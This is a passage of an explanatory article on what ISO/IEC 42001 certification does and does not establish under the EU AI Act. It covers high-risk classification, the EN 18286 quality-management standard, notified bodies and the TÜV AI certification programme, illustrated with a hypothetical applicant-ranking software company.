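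The same problem could arise with the hypothetical ranking company. If its certificate covered only "the use of AI assistants in customer support," the model that ranks applicants would be outside its scope, even if the certificate were genuine, current and accredited. An employer buying the software needs a certificate whose scope includes the development and provision of the ranking system, preferably by name.

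## What the certificate does and does not do under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and having one does not make an AI system lawful in the European Union. TÜV NORD's German company makes this clearer than its Indonesian company does. On its page, the German company calls the certificate a "strong foundation for regulatory compliance" and tells clients to check which further obligations apply to them. The Indonesian company claims on its page that the standard gives organizations "the means to demonstrably comply with regulations and legislation, including the AI Act", and that complying with the standard reduces the risk of legal disputes and enforcement action.

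The German wording is accurate. The Indonesian wording is partly true, because a company with a working AIMS already has many of the records that the Act requires. But the certificate doesn't demonstrate compliance, and a reader could easily take the Indonesian wording to mean that it does. Many Indonesian customers may not be subject to the Act, since it applies to companies outside the EU only if they supply AI in the EU or people there use the output.

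### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

The Act's strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is to serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education, employment or law enforcement. The second is to be a product that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an outside assessment before sale.

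The hypothetical maker of applicant-ranking software is in the first group. Annex III lists systems that analyze and filter job applications, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, gives hiring as a key example of high-risk AI. The company can't use the exemption for systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work. That exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants by their likely suitability is profiling.

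These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), from the European Parliament and Council, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers delayed the rules because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. The postponement has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

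### What the provider has to do

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III sets requirements for the system itself, covering risk management, data governance, technical documentation, event logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Section 3 concerns the provider's conduct and includes Article 17, which requires a written quality management system.

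Under Article 17, the provider needs a strategy for complying with the Act and procedures for design, testing, data management, monitoring the system after sale, reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities. Before sale, it carries out a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the requirements. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, for most stand-alone systems, registers the system in an EU database.

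A quality management system under Article 17 has a different purpose from an AIMS, though the two sound similar. According to *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a webinar by the certifier BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), ISO/IEC 42001 is about whether an organization governs its AI responsibly, while Article 17 is about whether each AI system complies with the law throughout its life. A company can govern its AI well and still sell a system that breaks the law.

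### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference, providers that meet the standard benefit from a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may prove compliance in other ways, but then they have to demonstrate it in full themselves.

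ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it was not fully aligned with the Act, and the European standards bodies developed a separate standard, as Smith recounts in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Those bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in 2026, which put "EN" in front of its number but gave it no effect under the Act.

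The separate standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on October 14, 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

It is uncertain what legal benefit a provider gains from following EN 18286. Article 40(1) of the Act grants a presumption of conformity with the requirements in Section 2, and the European Commission's 2025 standardisation request also refers to Articles 9 to 15. But EN 18286 was written for Article 17, which is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a provider that follows the standard a presumption only for any parts of Articles 9 to 15 it covers, and none for Article 17. However, it would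 be odd for the Commission to cite a standard written for Article 17 if the citation had no effect on that article.

The provisions to which the Implementing Decision attaches the presumption of conformity are unconfirmed. A provider that wants to rely on the presumption should have a lawyer read the decision together with Annex ZA of EN 18286, which covers the standard's relationship to the Act. Whichever provisions the presumption covers, an authority would probably treat conformity with EN 18286 as good evidence of a proper quality management system.

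Even on the generous reading, meeting EN 18286 does not show that a system is accurate, secure or trained on suitable data. Separate standards are planned for those subjects, and BSI still listed them as drafts in July 2026. The presumption of conformity depends on meeting the standard, with or without a certificate. BSI obscures this when it describes "EN 18286 certification" as a possible route to presumed conformity.

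### What carries over from ISO/IEC 42001 and what is missing

BSI, which sells certification, assessment and training in this market, has published a comparison of the two standards. It gains if ISO/IEC 42001 clients believe they need a second standard and are already halfway to meeting it. Its slides also predate the citation and take some clause numbers from the draft, so clients should check those numbers against the published text.

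Naderi and colleagues find a high overlap between ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 in the general management clauses: context and scope, leadership, planning, support, performance evaluation and improvement. But the scope works differently under EN 18286, where the client starts from a defined set of AI systems and keeps evidence for each one.

The gaps are mostly in the requirements for individual systems. In the table, the subjects and EN 18286 clauses come from BSI, and the other two columns compare ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act.

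| Subject | EN 18286 clause | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the Act adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | 4.4 | Clause 4: identify relevant laws | A plan for meeting the Act, including the conformity assessment |
| Requirements for each system | 8.3.2.1 | Controls on objectives and specification (A.6) | The legal requirements, translated into specifications for that system |
| Verification and validation | 8.4 | A.6.2.4, by the client's own criteria | Tests that show the system meets the legal requirements |
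| Data management | 8.5 | Controls in A.7 | Legal criteria for data, including checks for bias |
| Technical documentation and instructions | 8.7 | A.6.2.7 and A.8.2 | A file with prescribed contents, ready for authorities |
| Communication with authorities | 7.3.3 | A.8.5, on reporting duties | Procedures for dealing with regulators and notified bodies |
| Post-market monitoring | 9.4 | Clause 9 and A.6.2.6 | A plan for collecting data on each system in customers' hands |
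| Serious incidents | 9.5 | A.8.4, on telling users | Reports to the authority within legal deadlines |

BSI is too strict in leaving the ISO/IEC 42001 column blank for incident reporting and contact with authorities, because Annex A has controls on incident notices and reporting duties. Those controls are a useful start, but a client can leave them out if its own risk assessment shows no need for them. A provider can't opt out of a legal duty that way.

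The certificate is more directly useful for AI literacy, a smaller duty that applies to nearly everyone. Providers and deployers (organizations that use AI in their work) must take measures to support it among their staff. Regulation 2026/1744 softened this from an obligation to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Records of training and awareness under clause 7 of ISO/IEC 42001 are sensible evidence of these measures, whatever the AI's risk category.

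For a provider with no high-risk systems, ISO/IEC 42001 may well be a better choice than EN 18286. BSI estimates that an auditor could fully assess only about 47 percent of EN 18286's clauses at such a company. Another 37 percent would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16 percent would not apply.

TÜV NORD's claim that certification lowers enforcement risk is plausible but unproven. A company that looks for faults and corrects them should break the law less often, and authorities setting a fine under the Act must consider the technical and organizational measures the company has taken. But they would look at the measures themselves, so a certificate would carry little weight if the company had ignored its own test results.

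### The ranking company before and after December 2027

The company receives its certificate on September 20, 2027, about ten weeks before the high-risk rules apply. If it waited until then to start preparing to comply with the Act, it would almost certainly miss the deadline.

The company can reuse much of its certification work to meet the AI Act's requirements. Its rule on applicants over 50 and the test reports on its training sets help show that it meets the requirements on data governance. The notice above every ranked list and the guide to overriding the ranking help with user information and human oversight. The company can also use the reports of harm it receives in its post-market monitoring.

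The company also has new work to do. It has to write a technical file on the ranking system and test the finished model against limits for accuracy and age bias that it sets in advance. It also needs a monitoring plan, under which, for example, customers report each month how many people over 50 applied and how many of them reached the top ten. Someone has to be responsible for contact with the authority, including when colleagues are on vacation.

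Suppose that on March 6, 2028, the monthly figures show that applicants over 50 reach the top ten only half as often as equally qualified younger ones. Under its AIMS, the company would record a nonconformity, look for the cause and inform customers as planned. The Act may also require it to report a serious incident. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and age discrimination in hiring can be one. If the company finds that its software caused such a breach, or that this is reasonably likely, it must report immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The deadline would be March 21, before TÜV NORD's first surveillance audit in June.

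The monthly retraining could also require a new conformity assessment. According to VDE, a German technology association, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires one unless the provider determined and documented the change in advance. The company should therefore describe in its first assessment what the retraining may change and which tests each new model must pass. A model that stays within those limits would not need a new assessment, but adding a feature that automatically rejects applicants would probably require one.

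Employers who buy the software have their own duties as deployers, which the ranking company's certificate does not fulfil. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is in use.

### When a notified body is needed

A notified body is an assessor that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under a particular EU law. Most stand-alone high-risk systems don't need one. Jacobs and colleagues write that for employment, education, law enforcement and the other areas in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, the provider uses internal control, which means it checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. No outsider has to approve the system before sale, even if the provider applies no harmonised standards.

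Article 43(2) of the Act therefore clearly allows the ranking company to assess itself. A slide advertising BSI's testing service wrongly suggests that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. *Notification*, from the German federal network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, makes almost as broad a claim. A client should not buy an outside assessment in the belief that the law requires one for hiring software, though it could still have good commercial reasons to buy one. Where the law relies on self-assessment, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may be the only time an outsider looks at the provider's processes before a customer does.

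Among stand-alone systems, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. Their providers can choose internal control only if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. EN 18286 alone is unlikely to qualify a provider for internal control while the standards for the Section 2 requirements are unfinished. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities use, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* sets out.

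This exception could matter to TÜV NORD's first client, Mentech. The Act's biometric category includes systems that infer people's emotions from their bodily data, and Mentech's HUME detects tension and stress. Whether HUME falls into that category depends on what data it uses and whether stress counts as an emotion rather than a physical state. Mentech has to answer that question even though it holds the certificate.

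AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure in that product's own law. If a medical device already needs a notified body, that body checks the AI requirements in the same assessment. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German accreditation body DAkkS but write in their own names, criticize this arrangement because some procedures for other products involve no audit of the quality management system, and because a product that needs no outside assessment is not classed as high-risk even if AI has made it more dangerous.

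### Is TÜV NORD a notified body under the Act?

There is no confirmation that any TÜV NORD company is a notified body under the AI Act. The group does not claim this status on its German or Indonesian service page for ISO/IEC 42001. A client who needs a notified body should look up the exact company in the Commission's public register and check that the entry covers the AI Act, because a company may be notified only for other products, such as medical devices.

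The accreditations from UKAS and the RvA cover the certification of management systems under ISO/IEC 17021-1, so they don't establish that a certifier qualifies as a notified body under the AI Act. For the notified-body procedure, European Accreditation prefers ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, because the assessor must examine the technical documentation as well as the management system. TÜV UK faces a further obstacle because a British company could be notified only under an agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom.

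Few assessors can have been notified early, because many member states were late in appointing the authorities that notify them. According to the Future of Life Institute, only nine states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by June 17, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

### The joint TÜV programme for AI systems

The TÜV organizations are also preparing a certificate for AI systems themselves. Their association, TÜV-Verband, announced the programme in Berlin on November 26, 2026, and plans to start regular operation in 2027. The certificate will let companies show which quality and safety requirements their systems meet in actual use, according to the association's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the German state police of Baden-Württemberg,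 and CoPilot Pflege, from the care sector.

TÜV AI.Lab, founded in 2023, developed three tests, which Hesse (2026) describes in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*:

- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems that are not high-risk.
- AI Risk Coverage looks at the risks of a specific use. Assessors study documents and visit the provider to see how it limits those risks.
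- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how well it copes with unexpected input.

*TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* reports that clients can choose the tests separately and that the evidence they must supply depends on the system's use and risk. The final criteria had yet to incorporate lessons from the pilots, so it is too early to judge how demanding they are. The association also cites a survey of 1,009 people in which 73 percent considered voluntary AI certification important. The survey is evidence of demand, though the association's members sell the tests.

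These certificates are voluntary too, and they don't replace the conformity assessment that the Act requires. The AI Core Check isn't an option for the ranking company because the company's software is high-risk. AI Assurance comes closest to what the company's customers want to know, since it involves testing the system as well as the company's procedures. Before ordering it, the company should ask whether the selected properties include the treatment of older applicants, and whether the certificate would remain valid if a new model replaced the tested one a month later.
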